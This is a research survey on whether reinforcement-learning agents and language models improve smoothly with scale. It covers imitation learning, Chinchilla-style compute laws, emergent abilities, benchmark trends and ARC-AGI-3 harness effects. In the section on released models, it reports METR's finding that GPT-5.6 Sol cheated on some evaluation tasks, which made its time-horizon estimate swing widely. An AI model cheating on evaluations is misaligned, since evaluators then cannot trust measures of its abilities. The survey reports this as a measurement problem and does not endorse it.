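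Training on more ordinary levels would not correct the agent's target, because running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward on all of them. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly, and moving it in more levels helped further. A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reproduced the effect and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them in any part of new levels.

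Agents needed more varied training in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. When they trained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

In a third game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training but plentiful in the test, where the agents often collected every key before opening the remaining chests. This delayed their reward without increasing it.

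### Is there a smooth curve for transfer?

The best evidence for a smooth curve comes from testing agents on new levels of the same game, which is a mild form of zero-shot transfer. Zheng and colleagues fitted an Elo law to this kind of transfer. The law held roughly up to a hundred times the compute used to fit it, although its two longest forecasts were both too high.

Even on new levels, the benefit of a larger network depends on its design. *Impoola* (2025) compares three image encoders at several widths across all the Procgen games and finds that the one with average pooling generalises better than the two standard ones. According to the paper, adding parameters in deep reinforcement learning does not follow scaling laws as it does in other areas of deep learning.

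On new tasks from the same space, AdA's scores follow a roughly straight line across a 44-fold range of network sizes, but nobody has used that line to predict the scores of larger networks. In Kinetix, success on the large hand-made levels did not rise steadily even within a training run.

Nobody appears to have fitted a curve to small runs and then used it to predict how well larger runs transfer to environments with different rules or appearance. Korniak and colleagues measured success at five points between 1 and 144 tasks but did not fit a curve. In other simulated robot experiments, agents learned new tasks faster and reached higher final scores when they started from a larger critic or one pretrained on more tasks. These results support the claim that transfer improves with scale, but they don't show that a fitted curve can predict it.

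A formula based only on the number of training tasks would probably miss effects like the late improvement on wine bottles. Researchers could instead measure how similar each test object is to the training objects, for example by checking whether the same grasp works on both. Then, before running the experiment, they could predict which unseen objects will benefit from a larger training set.

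## Do agents that learn by imitation scale more smoothly than agents that learn from reward?

An agent can also learn by copying recorded play. In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, a network learns to predict the demonstrator's action at each step. Its loss is the same as a language model's, with actions in place of words. The dataset is fixed, so the agent doesn't have to find rewards by exploring, and a change in its policy doesn't change its training data.

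Imitation can therefore help locate the cause of uneven scaling. If cloned agents improve smoothly in games where reward-trained agents stall, the trouble probably comes from learning from reward rather than from the difficulty of acting in a game. Schaul and colleagues saw this in their two-situation example, where the plateau vanished once a teacher supplied the correct action. But the comparison is fair only if researchers judge both kinds of agent by the same measure, because a smooth loss for one and an uneven return for the other might reflect only the difference between loss and return.

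### Clones in Atari and NetHack

Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, measured how both kinds of agent scale. They trained an expert with PPO on each of eight Atari games, recorded about a billion steps of its play, and trained networks of 1,000 to 5 million parameters to copy it. For NetHack, they used recordings of AutoAscend, a hand-written program that played better than any neural network. They extended an existing set of these recordings from 3 billion steps to 55 billion, and trained transformers with 200,000 to 200 million parameters.

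They used compute budgets of up to 5×10¹⁸ operations. At each budget, the loss had a clear minimum at one network size, and these minima fell as a power law plus a constant in compute. Return had a matching peak at each budget, and the peaks followed

1/R = a·C^(−γ) + b

where R is the best mean return, C is compute, and the other symbols are fitted constants. As compute grows, R approaches a ceiling of 1/b. In Atari, the ceiling was the expert's own mean return, and the clones reached it in every game except Space Invaders, where the researchers did not use enough compute. Return also rose smoothly as loss fell, without sudden jumps.

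Because most of the imitation agents had already matched their experts in Atari, Tuyls and colleagues tested their forecasts in NetHack. A network with 138 million parameters, trained on 40 billion steps, had almost exactly the predicted loss. Two smaller networks earned slightly higher returns than predicted, perhaps because these final runs used a better learning-rate schedule.

These forecasts did not extend far beyond the fitted data, however. I estimated compute with the researchers' approximation of six operations per parameter per step. The loss forecast extended to about 7 times the most compute used in the fits, and the return forecasts to about 1.5 and 3 times. Zheng and colleagues tested their forecasts for reward-trained agents at 10 and 100 times the most compute used in their fits.

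The best NetHack clone scored 7,784 points with one standard character, compared with 4,504 for the previous best agent trained only on recordings. The recorded games averaged 17,274. The fitted curve is smooth but levels off well below that score, which predicts that more compute will eventually stop helping. One possible reason is that AutoAscend keeps track of events from long ago. Lengthening the clones' memory to 4,096 steps improved their loss considerably.

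### NetHack learned from reward

For a direct comparison in the same study, Tuyls and colleagues also trained NetHack agents from reward with IMPALA, using 100,000 to 50 million parameters and budgets of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations. The best score at each budget also rose smoothly with compute, although individual learning curves were noisy and each point came from a single seed. This is evidence that agents that learn from reward can scale smoothly.

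The forecasts for larger runs were less certain. One way of fitting the results predicted that reaching the average human score of 127,000 would take 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion interactions, while another predicted 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion interactions. The two methods gave similar exponents for the best network size when fitted to the clones' loss (0.61 and 0.59), but differed more when fitted to their return (0.51 and 0.61). Since the methods disagree about return even when agents learn by imitation, some of the disagreement about reward-trained agents may come from using return as the measure.

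The comparison is limited because the reward-trained agents played a version of NetHack with fewer actions, as results in the full version were too noisy at these budgets. Tuyls and colleagues also chose games that award points fairly often, and excluded Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare. Agents that learn from reward have the most trouble when rewards are rare, so the comparison may miss the main advantage of imitation.

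### Recordings of human players

*Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) trained clones and world models on 8.6 years of human play from Bleeding Edge, a combat game between teams of four. The world models predict the next image from earlier images and actions. Some networks received each image as a sequence of tokens, each a code for part of the picture. Others received a single summary of the image from a small encoder.

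| What the network predicts | Form of each image | Exponent for best size against compute |
|---|---|---|
| Next image | 256 tokens | 0.49 |
| Next image | 540 tokens | 0.62 |
| Next action | 540 tokens | 0.32 |
| Next action | One summary | 0.66 |

These exponents vary almost as much as those Hilton and colleagues found for reward-trained agents, which ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8. A fixed dataset therefore doesn't guarantee a common exponent, even within one game. The estimates also depend on the fitting method. A second method gives 0.47 instead of 0.66 for the clone with image summaries. The 0.32 estimate comes only from the second method, because most of the networks in that experiment hadn't trained long enough for the first.

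Pearce and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low figure. First, with 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens per step, a world model receives feedback on 97% of its tokens and a clone on only 3%. Second, actions are less specific than images, since a player might run forward to chase an enemy or to escape one. To test this explanation, they trained small networks to predict characters in Shakespeare. When they gave feedback only on the last of every 16 characters and sorted all characters into two classes, the exponent fell from 0.63 to 0.15.

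They tested the law for the 256-token world model by training a network of 894 million parameters with ten times the compute of the earlier runs. At the point in the run where the loss came closest to the forecast, the network size and amount of data agreed well with the fitted laws. A small gap in loss remained, which they attribute to limited tuning. This is a weaker test than a forecast for a fixed budget, because they chose the point after seeing the run.

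More recent studies use recordings from many games. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters to imitate human play, using more than 8,300 hours of recordings. As the share of the data used rose from 6% to 100%, test loss followed a clear power law. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On games outside the training set, this pretraining improved success rates by up to 52% relative to models trained from scratch. ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) reports continued gains as its training data grew to cover more games and other material. NitroGen's best-case gain and the upward trend in Game-TARS do not establish a scaling law.

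### Imitating a learner

Agents can also imitate the process of learning. In algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, researchers first train agents from reward on many tasks and record their episodes throughout training. A sequence model, such as a transformer, then learns to predict each action from a history that spans several episodes. To predict well, it has to capture how the recorded agent improved. In a new task, the model can improve by using the history of its own attempts, without any change to its parameters.

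*XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) provides a record of 113 billion steps of such learning on 28,876 XLand-MiniGrid tasks with up to nine rules. It also provides a smaller set of about 20 billion steps on 10,000 tasks without rules. A transformer trained on the smaller set raised its return on unseen tasks from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. A transformer trained on the larger set reached a similar return but improved faster. It solved simple tasks from its own training set but did worse as the chains of rules became deeper.

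Poor performance in the recordings probably doesn't explain the low returns, because the recorded agents finished with a mean return of about 0.9. But the recordings may have shown too little improvement for the transformer to copy. Training from scratch often failed on the hardest tasks, so Nikulin and colleagues started the recorded agents from one already trained on 65,000 tasks. As a result, many of the recordings begin with a high return.

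A second method, the decision-pretrained transformer, learns to predict an expert's action from a random sample of experience in the same task. It failed even on the simplest tasks. The researchers think it failed because the agent sees only part of the grid.

The larger set also has more tasks and deeper rules, so it is hard to say how much the extra data helped. Nikulin and colleagues describe a cleaner test, in which researchers could use the dataset to train one transformer on a single history from each of 30,000 tasks and another on 32 histories from each of about 900. Both would see the same amount of data, so a difference in performance would show the effect of task variety.

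In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) replaced the transformer with Mamba, a network that carries forward a running summary of the past. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the history, while a transformer's grows with the square of that length. Mamba did better than a transformer of similar size on four simulated robot tasks. In one, a running robot had to discover the desired speed, and the model adapted only when its memory was long enough for the whole condensed learning history. In the simplest task, a shorter memory led to faster learning. The experiments varied memory length but did not produce a scaling law for network size or data.

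Beaussant and Mounsif also point out that some reinforcement-learning algorithms improve quickly but suffer sharp drops in performance, and that a model trained on their learning histories could reproduce the drops. They chose the algorithm for each environment partly to avoid this. Irregular learning from reward can therefore affect a student trained by algorithm distillation, even though its dataset is fixed.

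### From prediction to play

Pearce and colleagues did not measure how well their clones played. They argue that loss is a good substitute for return when a network never trains on the same data twice, and cite correlations stronger than −0.94 between loss and return in the games that Tuyls and colleagues studied. But each clone in those games copied a single skilled policy. Recordings of people mix strong and weak players, and a clone that predicts them better may reproduce their mistakes more faithfully. Even when the correlation is high across a wide range of agents, loss can also rank two particular agents wrongly.

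World models that predict better do not always reason better. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (2026), prediction error followed an approximate power law in network size and data. But after training on 1.5 million videos, a model with a billion parameters had a lower error than one with 70 million and did worse on all three measures of reasoning. Other measures of world models improve more regularly with size. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) compares five models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters, trained on a game with cars and a ball. The larger the model, the more accurately researchers could read the ball's position from its internal features. The effect of more data depended on the measure. Once the model had enough data, adding more did not change how individual frames looked, but the model followed the players' commands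 more faithfully.

An agent can predict actions well but still play poorly, because a mistake changes what it sees next. Suppose an agent trained by imitation makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers. It loses about 5 steps on average in a 100-step episode, but about 368 in a 1,000-step episode. The average number of lost steps initially grows with the square of the episode length, a pattern Ross and colleagues identified in earlier work on imitation.

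This need not make scaling uneven. If the probability of a mistake halves, the average loss in the longer episode falls from 368 steps to 213, so performance still rises smoothly if mistakes decline smoothly. Scaling can become uneven when more recordings improve the clone's predictions in the demonstrator's usual situations but don't teach it how to recover from unusual ones.

In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained a small network to copy a simulated expert at Klask, a table game in which players use magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal. As the training data grew from 80,000 to 5 million steps of play, the share of variation in the expert's actions that the network could predict on new recordings rose steadily from 0.44 to 0.67, but its results in play stayed about 0.015 goals per episode below the expert's. Sohm and colleagues consider compounding errors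 a likely cause of this gap, but they did not separate the effect of these errors from that of the opponent. They also kept the network at two layers of 64 units, so a larger network might have made better use of the data.

Yue and colleagues' clones also improved less steadily in play than in loss as the networks grew. From the smallest network to the largest, their scores in a shooting game (hits made minus hits received) were 24, 21, 28 and 37, and their lap times in a hovercraft race were 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds. The largest network had the best score and tied for the best lap time, but each network had only three trials, so some of the ups and downs may be noise.

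Yue and colleagues also describe causal confusion, in which a clone relies on a clue that predicts the action but did not cause it. For example, a driving agent may learn to brake when its own brake lights are on, and a game-playing agent may learn to repeat its last action. If a player changes keys once every 20 frames, repeating the last action is correct 95% of the time, but an agent that does only this will never turn a corner. Yue and colleagues found that more data and larger networks made their clones rely more on the real causes, so scale may reduce this problem.

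They traced another gap between prediction and play to the video files. The recordings were compressed, but the live game was not, and a slight difference between two methods of resizing the picture made the mismatch worse. Test loss could not reveal the problem because it was measured on compressed recordings. The researchers reduced the mismatch by using the same resizing method throughout and adding random distortions to the training images. They also had people take control when an agent got stuck, and added these corrections to the training data.

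Researchers could test for compounding errors directly in Klask because the expert is a program. They could let clones trained on different amounts of data play, then run the program on every position the clones reach to see which action it would take. If training on more data reduced the clones' error on the expert's own games but not in the positions the clones reach, more recordings of the expert would be unlikely to help.

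## How smooth is the record of language models?

The previous section's cloned agents improved more smoothly at predicting actions than at playing. Language models show a similar gap between predicting text and performing tasks. A claim that they improve smoothly could refer to their loss in pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), their scores on tasks such as arithmetic or exam questions, or the progress of the models that companies release from year to year. Some of these records are much smoother than others.

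### Pretraining loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made the best-known early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in parameters (exponent 0.076), data (0.095) and compute (0.050), provided nothing else limited the model.

These exponents are small, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. The trends showed no sign of bending at the upper end, but Kaplan and colleagues noted that they must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

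Two of their results have counterparts in research on agents. After an opening phase, a single formula described the loss for every network size N and number of training steps S:

L = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (S_c/S)^(α_S)

Hilton and colleagues fitted essentially this law to agents, with I^(−β) in place of the loss and interactions in place of training steps.

The other result concerns transfer. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, which differ from the web pages used in training. The loss on these texts was higher than the loss on web text by a roughly constant amount, and the two fell together. This is a mild form of transfer, since all these sources are ordinary writing. The closest result for agents is the Elo law that Zheng and colleagues fitted on new levels of the same game.

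### How a smooth fit gave the wrong model size

Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, so most of any increase in compute should go to a larger model. Developers largely followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on only about 300 billion tokens each.

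In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found a lower exponent for how the best model size grows with compute. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss at each amount of compute gave 0.50, equal-compute profiles gave 0.49, and a fitted formula for the loss gave 0.46. With an exponent of 0.50, ten times the compute is best used to train a model with about 3.2 times the parameters on 3.2 times the tokens. Under the older law, the best increase was about 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens.

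To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with the same compute budget as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Its budget was about 190 times the largest in their equal-compute profiles, so Zheng and colleagues exaggerate when they write that nobody validated these laws at a larger scale. The comparison shows that the new advice was better than the old, but not that 70 billion parameters was the best size for Chinchilla. The fitted formula gave about 40 billion.

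Later studies tried to find out why the first exponent was so high. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) began with a setup close to the original and changed one thing after another:

| Setup | Exponent for best size against compute |
|---|---|
| Close to the original | About 0.88 |
| Also counts the computation in the last layer | 0.70 |
| Also shortens the warm-up | 0.60 |
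| Also tunes the training settings | 0.52 |

The starting value is 0.88 because Kaplan and colleagues obtained that figure before adjusting compute for batch size, which lowered it to 0.73.

Warm-up is the opening period of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. In the original setup, it lasted about 1.57 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens in total. The warm-up was about eight times that long, so small models appeared to need far more data than they did.

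Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the gradual reduction of the learning rate after warm-up, which they said was too slow for the shorter runs. But the exponent in the table reached 0.52 without any such reduction, so their explanation may not be needed.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' use of small models and the way they counted parameters. They left out the embedding, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers and holds a large share of a small model's parameters. They did so partly because the scaling laws looked much cleaner without it, but the omission helped make their advice about model size wrong.

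The newer exponent has held up fairly well. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the work of Hoffmann and colleagues, other groups have also found that parameters and data should grow at roughly the same rate. But the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text.

### Small language models are hard to tune

Most agents in this field have fewer than 10 million parameters, so the fairest comparison is with language models of a similar size. These improve much less smoothly with scale than large ones do. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. At each size, they tried different numbers of randomly chosen training settings and kept the best.

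No scaling law was visible with four settings per size, and none could be fitted reliably with 16. A law appeared with 64 settings, but its forecasts were weak and became accurate only with 256.

Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. Being 95% sure of finding one takes 37 tries for the smaller model and 10 for the larger.

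If small agents are as sensitive to tuning as small language models, an uneven curve may reflect too little tuning. Zheng and colleagues searched widely over learning rates and batch sizes, which may partly explain why their forecasts worked as well as they did. Lourie and colleagues also warn that forecasts from small models reach statistical limits even after thorough tuning, because small errors compound as the curve extends.

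### The dispute over emergent abilities

Task scores have improved much less smoothly with scale than loss has. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance over a wide range of compute, then rises well above chance.

One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2×10²² operations, with 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models improved at about 10²³ operations, with 68 billion parameters. The same ability can therefore appear at different scales in different model families.

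In another example, the model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design, later succeeded with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute. So a plateau can look like a limit of the method when the model is simply too small. Plateaus in agents, such as the one Nikulin and colleagues found after a trillion steps in XLand-MiniGrid, could mislead in the same way.

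Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps come mainly from the scoring, as in the ten-step task described earlier. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the cases that others had labelled emergent used one of two metrics. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they re-scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, it improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above zero on exact answers.

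They also point out that researchers often test too few large models. The four GPT-3 models available to them had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, so even a gradual rise in performance between them would look like a jump.

Wei and colleagues had already found that on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved in small models while their scores stayed near chance. But they argued that harsh scoring can't fully explain the jumps in score, because it doesn't account for why the intermediate steps of a solution start to improve, and because jumps also occur in classification tasks, which have no long answer to get exactly right. They added that the loss did not predict the scale at which the score would start to rise.

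*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* partly solves that last problem. In its experiments, scores on two sets of exam questions began to rise once pretraining loss fell below a certain value. If that value is the same for models of different sizes, researchers can use it to forecast when a larger model will reach it, but they must first train a model past that value to find it.

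*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. Researchers therefore have to check, for each task, whether a jump remains when they use a finer metric, more test questions and more model sizes.

### Can anyone forecast task scores?

The share of tasks that improve predictably may be quite low. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a simple function of pretraining loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped, showed no trend, or were too noisy to judge.

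Small changes to an experiment could also change the shape of the curve. One test of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which used different model designs and a different number of answer choices. The text used to measure loss mattered too. On a test of conversational questions, models trained on one collection of web text looked better than models trained on another when researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code.

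Some trends may be missing because the range of models tested was too narrow. Performance on a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend across models with similar losses, but it did show one across models with a wider range of losses.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy directly from compute, without using loss as an intermediate step. Their law is

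−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The law allows accuracy to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, for example, accuracy can go from 1% to 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. The formula uses the same transformation that gave the best forecasts in the ten-step task.

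The researchers fitted the law to smaller runs and forecast accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean error across 12 tests was about 2 percentage points. It was 0.5 points on a set of science questions and 5.6 on a set of mathematical word problems. Forecasts that first predicted an intermediate measure, such as loss, were less accurate because the errors from the two steps added up.

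The optimistic and pessimistic results conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues chose well-known tests, kept the training recipe constant, and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. Their law therefore describes improvement once it has begun, but it can't forecast when a model still scoring near chance will start to improve, which is the hard part of the dispute over emergence. In their work on agents, Hilton and colleagues similarly left the early part of training out of their CoinRun curve.

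*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tries a longer forecast, from the first 80,000 steps of a training run to step 1.4 million, or about 18 times the compute. It replaces the usual loss with other measures that might predict accuracy better. One reason it cites for why loss can be a poor guide is that accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. The model's probability for the correct answer can therefore rise without changing the score, as long as a wrong answer remains more probable.

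According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models that used at most a thousandth of its compute. Average performance across the problems followed a smooth curve, although performance on individual problems could get worse before it improved as compute increased.

### Released models over time

Most public graphs of AI progress show the scores of released models by date. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. An update with data to September 2026 puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

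METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

These measurements have become less certain as models have improved. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June 2026 it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Another way of scoring them gave 71 hours. The highest and lowest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days.

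Trends like these are not scaling laws, because more than scale changes between releases. A company may change the training method and the tools the model can use, as well as compute, data and parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, can change task scores substantially without any change in pretraining compute. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) finds that models trained with the same compute on different data get different scores on two common tests.

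A steady trend over time may therefore reflect steady growth in spending and research. If companies stopped increasing their budgets, the trend could slow sharply even if every scaling law still held.

A graph of the best score to date also can't go down. If a company trains a larger model that scores lower than its predecessor, the line stays flat until another model beats the record. Agent studies that plot every network size can show reversals like the one in Craftax, but a record of the best released models can't.

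### ARC-AGI-3

Researchers seldom test agents and language models on the same tasks. The closest thing to a shared test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. As in XLand-MiniGrid, the player has to discover the rules by experiment.

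Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers checked that a million steps of random play do not complete any level after the first. An agent that relies on finding success by chance would therefore have almost nothing to learn from after that level.

The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They asked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the length of two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test comes closer to measuring variety in rules than a count of environments does.

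People can solve all of the games in ARC-AGI-3. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra on the Standard harness.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long records of play. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter. With its reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

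OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an effect in GPT-5.6 Sol similar to the one in Astra. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level of one game, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Much of the rise in scores can therefore come from better access to memory, with no change in the model's size or training.

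By November 2026 the strongest models had almost nothing left to gain. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these scores for models added since 7 October, alongside scores on two older sets of grid puzzles that involve no interaction:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
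| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

On ARC-AGI-2, the models' scores are spread between 57.5% and 95.8%. On ARC-AGI-3, every model scores either below 6% or above 97%. The scores may come from different harnesses, which could account for much of this gap, so it may not reflect a sudden change in ability.

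The scoring formula also exaggerates differences. It divides the human baseline's number of actions by the system's and squares the result. A system that completes every level with ten times as many actions as the baseline scores 1%, one that takes twice as many scores 25%, and one that takes the same number scores 100%. A steady fall in wasted actions would therefore produce a steep rise in the score. Researchers could check for this by separately plotting levels completed and actions per completed level for models of many sizes on one harness.

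Small learning agents did comparatively well at first. StochasticGoose, the top system in a preview contest before the full release, used reinforcement learning with a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives its score as 12.58%. The best frontier model scored 0.50% at the release, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the games were different and the scoring may have been too.

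By mid-2026, a language model had also taken the lead among small systems. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prize, for entries up to 30 June, to a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. No published curve appears to show how a small agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 changes with network size or training, so the benchmark doesn't yet show which kind of system scales more smoothly.

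### Comparing like with like

Comparing a language model's loss with an agent's return is unfair. The fair comparison for pretraining loss is a behavior-cloned agent's loss, which also falls along a smooth curve. An agent's return or success rate should instead be compared with a language model's score on a task, which is often irregular too.

The exponents for best size are also comparable, since both come from choosing the best network at each compute budget. The language-model exponent fell from 0.88 to 0.52 when researchers changed only the way they counted and tuned, so the wide range that Hilton and colleagues found for agents does not necessarily rule out a general law. Hilton and colleagues note that their method was closer to Kaplan and colleagues' than to the more careful method of Hoffmann and colleagues. Using equal-compute profiles, Zheng and colleagues got 0.44 and 0.43 for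 agents, not far from the 0.49 that the same method gives for language.

The coefficients differ more. For the same compute, the best network for Procgen or Dota 2 is smaller than the best language model, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Hilton and colleagues think this is because an agent gets slower feedback on its actions than a language model gets on its predictions.

Forecasts are the hardest test, and here the record of language models on tasks is not clearly better than that of agents:

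| What researchers forecast | Compute beyond the fitted runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language models: accuracy on 12 tests | Up to 6.7 times | Mean error of 2 percentage points |
| Language models: GPT-4's success at programming | 1,000 times | Smooth on average, irregular on single problems |
| Cloned agents: return in NetHack | About 1.5 and 3 times | Slightly better than forecast |
| Reward-trained agents: Elo in StarPilot and Craftax | 100 times | About 80 points too low in both |

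The errors are in different units, so the table can't rank the forecasts by accuracy. It does show that researchers have tested forecasts for agents over distances as long as many of those for language-model tasks.

The bigger difference is the number of tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted how many of 46 language tasks improved predictably, while Zheng and colleagues forecast performance in only two games. If only 39% of games scaled predictably, as with those language tasks, two games picked at random would both do so about 15% of the time. Both forecasts could therefore have been fairly successful even if most games scale irregularly.

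## Does reinforcement learning in many environments scale smoothly for language models?

After pretraining, developers often train a language model further by reinforcement learning. The model solves maths problems, fixes software bugs or uses websites, and receives a reward when it succeeds. Researchers have begun to fit scaling laws to this stage, including laws for the number of environments. These models have hundreds of times as many parameters as most small agents, and they start with extensive knowledge from pretraining.

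### Starting from partial success

Unlike an untrained network, a pretrained model can read the instructions and make sensible attempts, so some succeed from the start.

This matters a great deal in GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models from reward. The model attempts each problem n times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. With a success rate of p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

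1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 56% chance of including at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that chance is only 0.16%, so the agent would learn from about one group in 600.

Because the model already succeeds sometimes, training may mostly draw out skills it has. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, distinguish two kinds of improvement. Sharpening makes the model more reliable on problems it can sometimes solve, and they measure it by the share of problems solved in all four of four attempts. Wider coverage means the model solves more problems at least occasionally, and they measure it by the share solved at least once in four attempts. If the success rate on a problem rises from 50% to 90%, the chance of at least one success in four attempts rises only from 94% to nearly 100%, but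 the chance of four successes rises from 6% to 66%.

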